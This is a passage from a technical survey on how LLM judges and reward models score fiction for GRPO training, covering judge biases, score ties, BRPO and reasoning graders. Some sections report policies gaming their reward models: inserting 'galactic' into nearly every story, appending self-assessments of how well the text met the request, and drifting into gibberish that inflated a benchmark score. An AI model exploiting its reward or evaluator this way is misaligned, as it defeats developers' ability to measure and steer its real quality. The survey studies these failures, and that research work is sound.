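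Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would stop the bonus from cancelling but would not obviously help, because it would double the advantages for pairs the judge already gets right in both orders. Training would then concentrate on the pairs that need it least. A useful bonus has to differ between completions in the same group. Training could do this by matching each completion with one from the other order and rewarding it only if both are correct.

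The same study used a simpler correction for its answer-only judges, training them on each pair in both orders with the correct answer adjusted to match. This doubles the number of training examples but adds no computation when the judge is in use.

### Leniency and the halo effect

A lenient judge gives higher scores than people do, and a severe one gives lower scores. The perfect fives from Tutone and colleagues' judge are an extreme case of leniency, but many judges are severe. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them averaged up to 189 points below the human reference. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that had given the fives, was the only lenient one, averaging 30 points above the reference. On four sets of English essays, including one of long narratives, even Llama was harsher than trained human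 raters.

Agreement statistics can easily fail to show these differences. All 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. Such a shift doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, so leniency harms training mainly when it produces ties at the top of the scale.

The standard correction is to have people score a few texts and adjust the judge's scores to match. With 100 human-scored essays, subtracting each judge's average error reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160. A constant adjustment can't fix the remaining error, which comes from disagreements about particular essays, or separate drafts that all received a 5. Each new version of a judge also needs a new adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer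 who switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two training runs could easily think the second policy was worse.

The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let one impression influence their scores on every criterion. A judge who loves a story's prose, for example, may also give it high marks for plot. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Sunkavalli traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's 1920 research on human ratings. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so correlated marks alone don't show a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured the remaining correlation between criteria.

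The evidence so far doesn't show that model judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people. On the long narrative essays, the median correlation was 0.37 for the language models, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the two human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that the models had the stronger halo, but it used different essays and criteria for people and models.

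Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper judges. But the judge then has to process the text once per criterion, or 14 times for the TTCW tests. Separate prompts don't eliminate leniency, since Tutone and colleagues used them and still got the scores of five.

### Judging from notes instead of the text

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, go further and hide the response from the judge. In their system, CreaEval, one model reads the response and writes structured notes on each criterion. A second model then assigns scores using only the notes and the scoring guide. This is meant to prevent length or polish from directly influencing the scores.

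The main test of CreaEval uses 200 creative problem-solving responses, in which a language model identifies problems in a future scenario, chooses one and develops a plan to solve it. CreaEval's agreement with human scores averaged 0.64 on a kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, compared with 0.24 for direct scoring. Separating the analysis from the scoring seems to matter, because a version in which one model did both reached only 0.21. CreaEval's originality scores were also spread much like the human ones, while the other prompting methods gave mostly high scores.

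The effect on length was small. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the length of the final plan and its score for development, meaning how detailed the plan is, was 5.81% lower than with direct scoring. This is a relative change, so a correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.47. Three methods that made the judge reason at greater length raised the correlation instead. Longer plans should score somewhat higher for development, so a comparison with direct scoring can't show how much of the correlation was bias. Agreement with people on development rose from 0.17 to 0.51, far more than the small change in correlation with length could explain.

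On the TTCW stories, CreaEval's average agreement was 0.71, compared with 0.36 for direct scoring and 0.58 for Li, Zhu and colleagues' reference-based method. It took about six times as long as direct scoring on the problem-solving task and used about three times as many tokens. The judge never sees the prose, so it can miss a story's rhythm or voice if the notes don't describe them. Any bias in the notes also affects every judge that uses them. The four judges Wang and colleagues tried gave very similar scores, but all four read the same notes, so their agreement doesn't rule out such a bias.

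### Finding biases nobody listed

All these corrections require someone to suspect a bias first. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search, starting with seven known biases. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to include features that might sway the judge, while trying to keep the answers wrong. When the judge picks one of these answers, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. The system then tests each candidate bias on questions with known answers and keeps those that increase the judge's errors. The new biases are used in the next round, for up to four rounds.

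This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models. One was a "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Answers rewritten to include the biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. That figure is probably too high, because the system keeps a candidate after any increase in errors, and some increases will be due to chance.

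BiasScope depends on knowing which answer is correct. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is still wrong after a rewrite makes it more novel, but the same change might improve a story. Using the method on fiction would require readers to compare the original and rewritten versions.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for biases in fiction during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent drafts with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty each time. A smaller model checks every draft for the habits on the current list, and each habit it finds lowers the draft's reward by 0.5.

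With LitBench's reward model and no penalties, almost all the policy's stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A developer would be unlikely to list that bias in advance. After 200 steps, the policy trained with penalties scored 60.5 on a separate creative-writing benchmark, compared with 54.8 without them. However, the method can miss undesirable habits, because the model that proposes the penalties also identifies which habits are undesirable, and it may not detect those it shares.

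## What a single score leaves out

A grader with no length, order or leniency bias would still give the policy only one number per story. That number can hide small differences in quality, the reason one story is better than another, the place where a story succeeds or fails, and the mix of qualities behind the score. Small differences are the easiest to recover, but the methods that recover them can also amplify the grader's noise and bias.

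### How rounding changes the lesson

Suppose a policy writes four drafts with true qualities of 8.4, 7.6, 8.1 and 8.6 out of 10. A judge that gives only whole numbers scores them 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean score is 8.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column.

| True quality | Advantage without rounding | Rounded score | Advantage with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
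| 8.4 | +0.60 | 8 | −0.58 |
| 7.6 | −1.53 | 8 | −0.58 |
| 8.1 | −0.20 | 8 | −0.58 |
| 8.6 | +1.13 | 9 | +1.73 |

The 8.4 draft is the second best, so GRPO should make writing like it more likely. After rounding, it gets the same negative advantage as the worst draft, which originally scored 0.8 lower. Rounding also raises the difference in advantage between the two best drafts from 0.53 to 2.31, though their original scores differ by only 0.2. If the judge gave all four drafts an 8, the policy would learn nothing from them.

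Ties can do more harm when the reward has other parts. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to plan, proves that a judge score does not affect the ranking if it is the same for the whole group. Suppose a story's reward is a quality score minus a small length penalty. If four drafts tie on quality and one has a penalty of 0.01, that draft gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the policy learns only about length.

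### How often scores tie

A scale with more points does not guarantee finer scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 general chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Some ties may have been correct, because two of the four answers came from the same model as a duplicate control. Those two answers form one of the six pairs for each prompt, and the reference labels tied at about that rate (16.1%). Even if all the duplicate pairs deserved a tie, GPT-5 still tied about 60% of the rest.

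Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to have better answers. The lower correlation matters more for training with GRPO, which compares only drafts for the same prompt, although Landesberg did not train a policy.

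When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it could detect many of the differences that its scores did not show. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference labels did not. However, when Landesberg had judges compare all four answers with one another and took the number of tokens into account, comparison did worse than scoring.

Finer scores can also improve training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. A judge model scored each response against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false answers or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and led to higher test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, though most gains were small. Ratings did better in 7 of 8 comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only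 3 of 8 with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false answers, so they probably helped by separating more of the responses.

*POLARIS* warns that a policy's drafts can also get increasingly similar rewards as training goes on, which makes them harder to separate and slows learning. It therefore adds a human-written story to each group and trains the policy towards that story too. The mean and standard deviation still come only from the policy's own drafts, so the policy can imitate the human story, but the story does not help rank those drafts.

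### Finer scores from the same judge

A judge that outputs an 8 has usually given some probability to 7 and 9 as well. A developer can use these probabilities to calculate an average score:

score = Σ s × P(s), where s runs over the possible scores.

If the judge gives story A probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 7, 8 and 9, its average score is 8.2. If story B has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same scores, its average is 7.8. Both stories would have received an 8 if the judge's most likely score had been used instead.

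G-Eval, a method from 2023, was an early version of this idea. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that G-Eval's score probabilities may not add up to 1, because the judge can give some probability to words that aren't scores. Their method corrects this and asks for scores on a finer scale. With Llama 3.1 70B judging answers to general questions, it reduced conflicts between the judge's scores and its direct comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89%. Part of this reduction comes just from having fewer tied scores. A tie counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would resolve about half of those conflicts.

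If a judge doesn't provide its probabilities, a developer can sample its score several times and take the average. *IRPM* (2026) reports that a pointwise generative reward model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and that averaging eight sampled scores substantially reduced these ties. Repetition also makes verdicts more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, 13.6% of single verdicts changed when the judge repeated them with random sampling. But for the least stable 28% of questions, reaching 90% reliability would take 15 or more repetitions. Even scoring each of eight drafts eight times takes 64 calls to the judge per prompt.

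A developer can also have the judge rank the drafts within a group. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a version in which the judge ranks all the drafts at once, and the ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to −1. For the four drafts in the table, the advantages would be 0.45, −1.34, −0.45 and 1.34, which are much closer to the correct values than those from rounding. But ranking discards the size of the gaps in quality, so drafts worth 8.6, 8.5, 8.4 and 4.0 would get the same four rewards as any other four drafts. It also forces the judge to choose an order when the drafts are equally good.

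*Tournament-GRPO* tested ranking during training, using research reports instead of fiction. In one version, the policy's eight drafts compete in pairs, and each winner gets a point and advances to the next round. The judge repeats the tournament several times, and each draft's total points become its reward. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament policy scored 55.1, compared with 50.6 for a policy trained by comparing every pair. A policy trained on one overall score per draft scored 32.1, the same as the model before training.

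The lead over comparing every pair may be due to luck in training. Repeating the tournament should steadily reduce noise, but with one, two, three, four and eight repetitions the version with pairs scored 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8, and these swings are larger than the lead. They are too small to explain the gap of more than 15 points between the tournaments and the single overall score. However, the same Qwen model judged the drafts in training and in the main test, so some of that gap may come from policies learning what this judge rates highly.

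### When extra digits mislead

Finer scores help only if the extra digits reflect quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose story A is worth 8.4 and story B 8.6, but the judge gives A an extra 0.4 for its length, raising its expected score to 8.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, A outscores B about 61% of the time when the judge scores each story once. With 25 scores per story, A has the higher average about 92% of the time, so averaging makes the wrong ranking more likely.

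Landesberg's experiments include a similar case. Using answer length to adjust the judges' scores broke many ties, and the judges' selections achieved 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement. But the adjusted scores agreed with the reference labels about which of two answers was better 3.7 percentage points less often.

Noise can also be much larger than the differences a developer hopes to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for comparisons of whole systems, even with scores averaged over a full benchmark. The median reported improvement was only 0.28 points. A single story's score is not averaged over many items, so its second decimal place probably means very little.

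GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If probability weighting turned the identical fives that Tutone and colleagues' judge gave into 4.99, 4.98, 4.99 and 4.98, the advantages would be 1, −1, 1 and −1, as large as if the stories had differed by several points. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses the same problem in recommendation systems. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained successfully with such rewards once the researchers also controlled length.

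### One bit and no reason

A pairwise verdict has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Errors reduce this further. If either story is equally likely to be better and the label is right 80% of the time, the label carries only

1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

about which story is better. The verdicts for all 43,827 LitBench training pairs contain at most 5.5 kilobytes of information, roughly as much storage as a thousand words of plain text. By comparison, a complete ranking of eight drafts has 40,320 possible outcomes and can carry up to 15.3 bits.

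A verdict also doesn't record why the evaluator preferred one story. Suppose the winning story is funnier, longer and set at sea. Any of these features could explain the verdict, and only other pairs can show which one mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model trained on comparisons can credit the wrong feature because each label contains so little information.

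Collecting ratings instead of preferences is not clearly better. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that a preference contains less information than a rating, but that some researchers have found preferences more accurate and easier for people to give. A rating's extra information helps little if people use the scale inconsistently.

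Written reasoning can improve a grader's verdict without giving the policy any more detail. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li and colleagues' reward model analyses two stories on several qualities before picking the better one, but the policy receives only +1 or −1. The method comes from *Writing-Zero* (2025), which compares each story with a reference story picked at random from the same group. If the reference is the best story, all the others get −1, and if it is the worst, they all get +1. With eight stories and consistent verdicts, this happens one time in four, and the rewards then don't distinguish between the other seven stories.

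### One reward for every word

A single score also doesn't show which parts of a story are good. If a draft with a clichéd opening scores well for its moving ending, standard GRPO reinforces the opening too. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which parts of an output earned the reward.

Training on many drafts solves part of this problem. If the cliché appears equally often in good and bad drafts, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, which keeps it from becoming more common but doesn't remove it. If every draft in the group contains the cliché, the comparison provides almost no pressure against it, because the advantages add up to zero. If it tends to appear in the same drafts as good endings, training will make it more common.

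*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured misplaced credit in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers estimated how much each segment changed the expected final reward. In successful outputs, about 1% to 5% of segments lowered the expected reward, yet a single advantage for the whole output would have reinforced them. Among outputs with an advantage near zero, 3% to 17% contained at least one segment that made a difference. The problem may be more common in fiction, because a story can succeed despite several weak paragraphs.

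Other methods estimate the value of each segment by sampling different continuations. *SD-GRPO* (2026) describes one called SPO, which cuts a chain of reasoning into segments and generates several continuations from each cut. If the average reward rises from one cut to the next, the segment between them gets credit. Researchers developed these methods for mathematics, programming and AI agents, where checking an answer often takes little effort.

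Fiction would require much more computation. With ten cuts and eight continuations from each, the judge would have to score 80 extra stories for every draft. The estimates would also be noisy. If the continuations' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of eight would have a standard error of 0.25, which is probably larger than most paragraphs' effect on the score.

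Scoring smaller segments of a text is not always better. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, argues that assigning credit to single tokens or sentences breaks up units of meaning and amplifies noise, so its method assigns credit by paragraph. *RELATE* (2026), on advertising text, assigns some rewards to individual tokens but keeps one reward per response for qualities it can't reliably trace to particular tokens. Pacing in a story is also hard to trace this way because it depends on how the scenes fit together. A single score loses more information when the fault is in a specific place, such as a cliché.

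### Several qualities in one number

A single score also merges qualities such as originality, coherence and voice. Suppose one story gets 9 for originality and 5 for coherence, while another gets 5 and 9. If the two qualities count equally, both stories get the same total and the same advantage, which doesn't reflect their different strengths. *POLARIS* uses a judge to score 16 core qualities separately, but combines the scores into one number before applying GRPO.

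Separate scores are useful only if the judge actually distinguishes the qualities. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on 500 difficult general queries, not on fiction. Four judge models compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regression to find out how well the five scores predicted that verdict:

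overall verdict = constant + Σ (weight × criterion score) + error.

Even with squares and products of the scores included, the criteria left 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 70.8% with reasoning and as high as 90.5% without it. The criterion scores also moved together, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Conciseness was more distinct, but it had little influence on the judges' overall verdicts.

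As with the halo effect, the correlations alone don't prove that the judges confused the criteria. The unexplained variation is harder to dismiss. It could arise because the prompt invited judges to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects, which a regression with fixed weights can't capture. But if each answer's scores on the different criteria were nearly the same, changing the weights would hardly have changed its total.

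Feuer and colleagues did not test whether the verdicts or the criterion scores were closer to human opinion. A verdict that differs from what the criterion scores imply may be noise, or it may reflect a real quality that the criteria omit. In either case, a developer who replaces a judge's overall verdict with the sum of its criterion scores could be training the policy towards a different goal.

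## Reward models that explain their verdicts

A grader that writes an analysis before its verdict can express much of what a single score leaves out. It might note that one story has the tighter plot and the other has livelier dialogue, then explain why plot should count for more. In *Rewarding Creativity* (January 2026), Li and colleagues at Alibaba built such a grader and used it to train a story-writing model. Their results are among the strongest for this approach, but the story-writing model never received the analysis.

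### Training a grader on screenwriters' choices

The story writer continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what happens next. The grader reads the same material and two candidate continuations. It compares the continuations on qualities such as coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fidelity to the outline, then picks one.

Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in over 4,000 pairs but did not record their reasons. To supply them, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once in each order. They kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400 examples.

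That is roughly 35% of the pairs, compared with the 25% that would have passed by random guessing. On a separate set of 500 pairs, Gemini agreed with screenwriters 60.0% of the time. If it was equally accurate here, its verdict must have changed with the order of the stories on about half the pairs and been wrong in both orders on another 15%. The filter checks only the verdict, so some of the surviving analyses probably give poor reasons for choosing the right story.

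Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to imitate the 1,400 analyses. They then continued with GRPO, using the screenwriters' pairs that Gemini had failed on and extra pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders. For each pair the grader wrote eight analyses. Each earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't, multiplied by a weight that depended on the grader's confidence:

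| | Confident | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Confidence here means low entropy, with the grader's probability concentrated on a few possible next tokens. An analysis counts as uncertain if its entropy is above the median for the batch. The weights are meant to focus training on confident errors and on correct but uncertain verdicts.

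They also give an uncertain analysis a higher reward than a confident one, whether its verdict is right or wrong. Suppose all eight verdicts are right, four of them confident and four uncertain. The mean reward is 1, and since this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is −0.5 for each confident analysis and +0.5 for each uncertain one. Training then makes the grader less confident although it has made no mistake. This may partly explain why the largest model's entropy kept rising during training, which Li and colleagues present as healthy exploration.

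### How well the grader matched the screenwriters

The test used the 500 separate pairs, which screenwriters had also labelled. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each grader agreed with the screenwriters.

| Grader | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | 51.8 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Reasoning, after imitation | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| Reasoning, after GRPO | 64.5 | 66.7 | 68.3 |

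Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0% as a prompted judge, 2 points above Gemini. With 500 pairs the margin of error is about 4 points, so the 32B grader's lead over the scalar model is well beyond chance, and its lead over Claude is probably real but could be small.

The scalar model is a weak baseline, though. Its 54.1% accuracy was little better than guessing, while Fein and colleagues' scalar model reached 78% on LitBench after training on 43,827 pairs. A generative grader starts with a language model's ability to compare texts in words, whereas a scalar model has to learn from the pairs how to turn a text into a number. The generative grader should therefore have the advantage with only a few thousand training pairs. The result doesn't show which would be more accurate with ten times the data.

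The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the data used to train the two models. The main text describes the screenwriters' 4,000 pairs as the core of the training data, but an appendix attributes the preference data for both the reasoning grader and the scalar model to machine annotations by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The same appendix refers to human judgments in the imitation stage and machine labels in the GRPO stage, but the main text puts the leftover human pairs in the GRPO stage too.

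The test labels come from screenwriters in every version, so the 68.3% still measures agreement with experts. But if most of the training labels came from language models, the grader learned mainly from cases where those models agreed, and it predicted screenwriters' judgments better than Gemini or Claude did alone. That is possible, since requiring agreement removes many errors. If so, a developer could get a similar grader without hiring screenwriters to label thousands of pairs.

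### The stories it trained

The story generator was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on some 5,000 excerpts from published novels, with outlines and character profiles that language models had reconstructed. They then trained it with GRPO and the new grader, and had people compare its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

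People preferred the GRPO-trained writer's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, with the rest tied. Against the same writer before GRPO, it won 72.4% and lost 17.5%. Against a writer trained with the scalar reward model, it won 66.8% and lost 20.9%.

The comparison with Gemini can't isolate the grader's contribution, because the writer model was also trained on thousands of excerpts from real novels. A fairer test changed only the grader used in training, and the full system won 62.7% of those comparisons. Li and colleagues conclude that the grader's explicit reasoning and "rich, multi-dimensional feedback" are critical for guiding the writer.

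The writer's training makes that conclusion doubtful. Each draft gets only +1 or −1 for beating or losing to a randomly chosen reference draft, which gets 0, and the program discards the analysis. The scalar model can give every draft its own number, so the writer trained with it probably had the finer reward, even though that writer did worse. The better explanation is that the reasoning grader picked the right story more often.

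Li and colleagues seem to have used the confidence weights in training the writer too, since they report that the full system won 58.9% of comparisons against a version without them. The weights would give the reward more than two values, but the extra values would reflect the writer's confidence rather than the grader's analysis.

### Where the conversion comes from

Li and colleagues took the conversion from *Writing-Zero*, by another Alibaba team, which calls it Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). The researchers had considered using one of the policy's earlier drafts as the reference, but the policy soon improves so much that it wins nearly every comparison. A reference picked at random from the current group of drafts improves along with the policy. It also requires only seven comparisons for eight drafts, instead of the 28 needed to compare every possible pair.

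A single BRPO reward is very coarse, but the rewards are better on average. If the grader ranks G drafts consistently and every draft is equally likely to be the reference, the draft in place j has an expected reward of

(G + 1 − 2j) / G.

For example, the second-best of eight drafts gets −1 if the best draft is the reference, 0 if it is the reference itself, and +1 in the other six cases, for an average of 0.625. The eight averages fall in equal steps from 0.875 to −0.875, so over many prompts BRPO rewards a draft according to its rank. Its rewards are noisier than rewards based directly on rank because each group of drafts is compared with only one reference.

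BRPO uses these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting the mean. To avoid lopsided groups, it drops a prompt if the absolute value of the summed rewards exceeds 60% of the group size. With 16 drafts and consistent verdicts, this happens when the reference ranks among the three or four best or worst, so the filter would discard about 40% of prompts.

If the grader votes more than once on each comparison, a draft earns +1 if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise, which biases the rewards downwards. When a draft is as good as the reference and the grader is effectively guessing, the draft wins both of two votes only a quarter of the time, for an average reward of −0.5. Training would then make good drafts less likely. The researchers leave open whether split votes should earn 0 instead. In their one test of two votes, the policy's scores rose very slightly.

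### A less accurate grader, a better writer

The *Writing-Zero* grader first writes criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each text. Like the screenwriters' grader, it learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly whichever text came first. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where a correct verdict earned the full accuracy reward of 1 only if the two scores differed by at least 2 points. A correct verdict with a half-point difference earned 0.25. This trained the grader to give clearly different texts widely separated scores, but BRPO ignores the size of the gap.

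The generative grader was right on 57.5% of the team's Chinese creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the team's scalar reward model. The scalar model had trained on about 200,000 pairs of all kinds, and the generative grader on about 10,000 writing pairs. The researchers stopped training the generative grader early. Near the end, it was either always right or always wrong on more than 95% of the prompts, which left almost nothing to learn from.

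Although the generative grader was less accurate, the policy trained with it did better on the team's main test, in which a separate reward model scored responses to 211 user requests. When training started from a base model, the policy trained with the generative grader and BRPO scored 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model and GRPO. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the scalar-trained policy scored higher, 8.87 to 8.29, but the researchers treat its score as inflated because it had begun to produce gibberish early in training.

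That policy had also learned to add explanations of how well its text met the request. These explanations made up 417 of the 1,872 units of length in its average output, compared with 58 of 1,292 for the policy trained with BRPO.

The human evidence is less decisive. It comes from a second pair of policies, both trained from an already fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, people preferred the BRPO policy's text 28 times and the scalar-trained policy's 18 times, and rated the other 120 about equal. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. People preferred the BRPO policy to the model it started from by 47 to 13, which is a much clearer lead.

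Even a clear win over the scalar model would leave the cause uncertain, because the two policies differed in both the grader and the algorithm. A scalar model's scores can easily be converted in the same way, to +1 for a draft that scores above the reference and −1 for one that scores below. Neither *Writing-Zero* nor *Rewarding Creativity* reports training a policy on scalar scores converted this way. The conversion may well account for much of any improvement, because it caps the reward, so a draft that exploits a fault in the grader gains no more than one that narrowly beats the reference.

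### A yes-or-no judge for greetings

Coarse rewards also did well in an experiment on much shorter texts. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. They compared two rewards, both used with GRPO.

The first reward came from a scalar reward model trained on 7,896 pairs labelled by a team of language-model agents. One agent argued for each greeting, another listed its faults, a third weighed the two, and a fourth checked the decision. The second reward came from an LLM judge that followed written principles and returned only 1 for a good greeting or 0 for a bad one. To improve the principles, Wei and colleagues had a second model write bad greetings that the judge would accept, and revised the judge's instructions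 when it made mistakes.

Trained evaluators then rated the greetings on five qualities. The table shows the percentage of greetings they found good, for the most common occasions and for ordinary ones.

| Training | Common | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Judge reward only | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then scalar reward | 94.6 | 91.2 |
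| Fine-tuning, then judge reward | 93.0 | 90.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better reward. The best policy trained with it leads by only 0.4 and 1.2 points here, but its lead on the evaluators' detailed scores is more convincing, at 2.65 to 2.42 out of 3 for creativity. However, the two best policies had different starting points, and when training started from the fine-tuned model with either reward, the scalar reward did slightly better on both kinds of occasion. The judge's real advantage was that it worked without fine-tuning, while training with the scalar reward alone failed to converge.

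Ties may explain why the judge did worse after fine-tuning. It already accepted 92.6% of the fine-tuned model's greetings for common occasions. If each greeting passed independently at that rate, all eight drafts would pass in 54% of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal. The untrained model's greetings passed 56.0% of the time, so only about 1% of its groups would tie. A yes-or-no reward can therefore be much more useful for training a weak writer than a good one.

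The labelling agents also show that a written critique can strongly influence a verdict, and that looking for only one kind of evidence can make a grader much worse. The full set of agents correctly judged 87.6% of 2,000 greetings that Wei and colleagues had sorted by how often users clicked on and copied them. Without the agent that listed faults, the system accepted every good greeting and nearly every bad one. It accepted only 7.4% of the good ones when the agent that argued for merits was removed instead.

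*UniCreative* reuses the greetings to validate its generative reward model, but measures agreement with LLM judges such as GPT-4o. A high score would mean that the reward model and the LLM judges have similar preferences, which people may not share.

### Does reasoning make a grader more accurate?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a grader should reason at all. Fein and colleagues' reasoning grader did worse on LitBench than their answer-only one. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) found that reasoning graders did better than answer-only graders at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In *EnGRICH*, by a different Li and colleagues, whether reasoning helped depended on what the training rewarded.

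| Experiment | How the grader learned to reason | Test labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fein and colleagues | Imitating GPT-4.1 | Reddit votes | 72%, against 78% for answer-only |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 4B | Imitating a 32B model | A 32B grader's verdicts | 64.7%, from 60.0% untrained |
| The same, 4B | GRPO | A 32B grader's verdicts | 83.2%, from 60.0% untrained |
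| Li and colleagues, *Rewarding Creativity*, 32B | Imitation, then GRPO | Screenwriters' choices | 68.3%, from 63.1% after imitation |
| Li and colleagues, *EnGRICH*, 12B | GRPO on verdicts | Reddit votes | 66.7%, from 67.0% untrained |
| The same, 12B | GRPO on verdicts and critiques | Reddit votes | 69.6%, from 67.0% untrained |

The most obvious difference is the training method. Imitation trains a grader to reproduce another model's explanation. If the explanation is 200 tokens long and the verdict is one token, the verdict makes up only about half a percent of the training target. The grader can also inherit the teacher's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 itself scored only 70% on LitBench. GRPO rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right verdict, so the grader's reasoning can depart from the teacher's. STaR, which trains a judge on its own explanations that reached the right answer, brought almost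 no improvement in the *Scaling Laws* experiment, scoring 60.7%.

The labels matter as well. The 83.2% measures agreement with a 32-billion-parameter grader, which itself agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time. If the small judge's departures from that grader had nothing to do with the grader's own mistakes, the judge would match the votes on

0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21 ≈ 69%

of pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because the two would tend to disagree on close pairs, where the large grader is less reliable. Still, 83.2% is not comparable with Fein and colleagues' 72%, and it doesn't establish that reasoning brings a grader closer to readers.

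The studies also use different baselines. Only Fein and colleagues and the *Scaling Laws* study compare reasoning graders with answer-only graders trained on the same labels, and the *Scaling Laws* study trained the two kinds with different methods. *Rewarding Creativity* has no answer-only generative grader, so its gain from GRPO shows that reinforcement learning improves a reasoning grader but doesn't show that the reasoning was necessary. The advantage of reasoning graders on static tests may not carry over to policy training, since the ranking often reversed in the *Scaling Laws* study when the graders were used to train policies.

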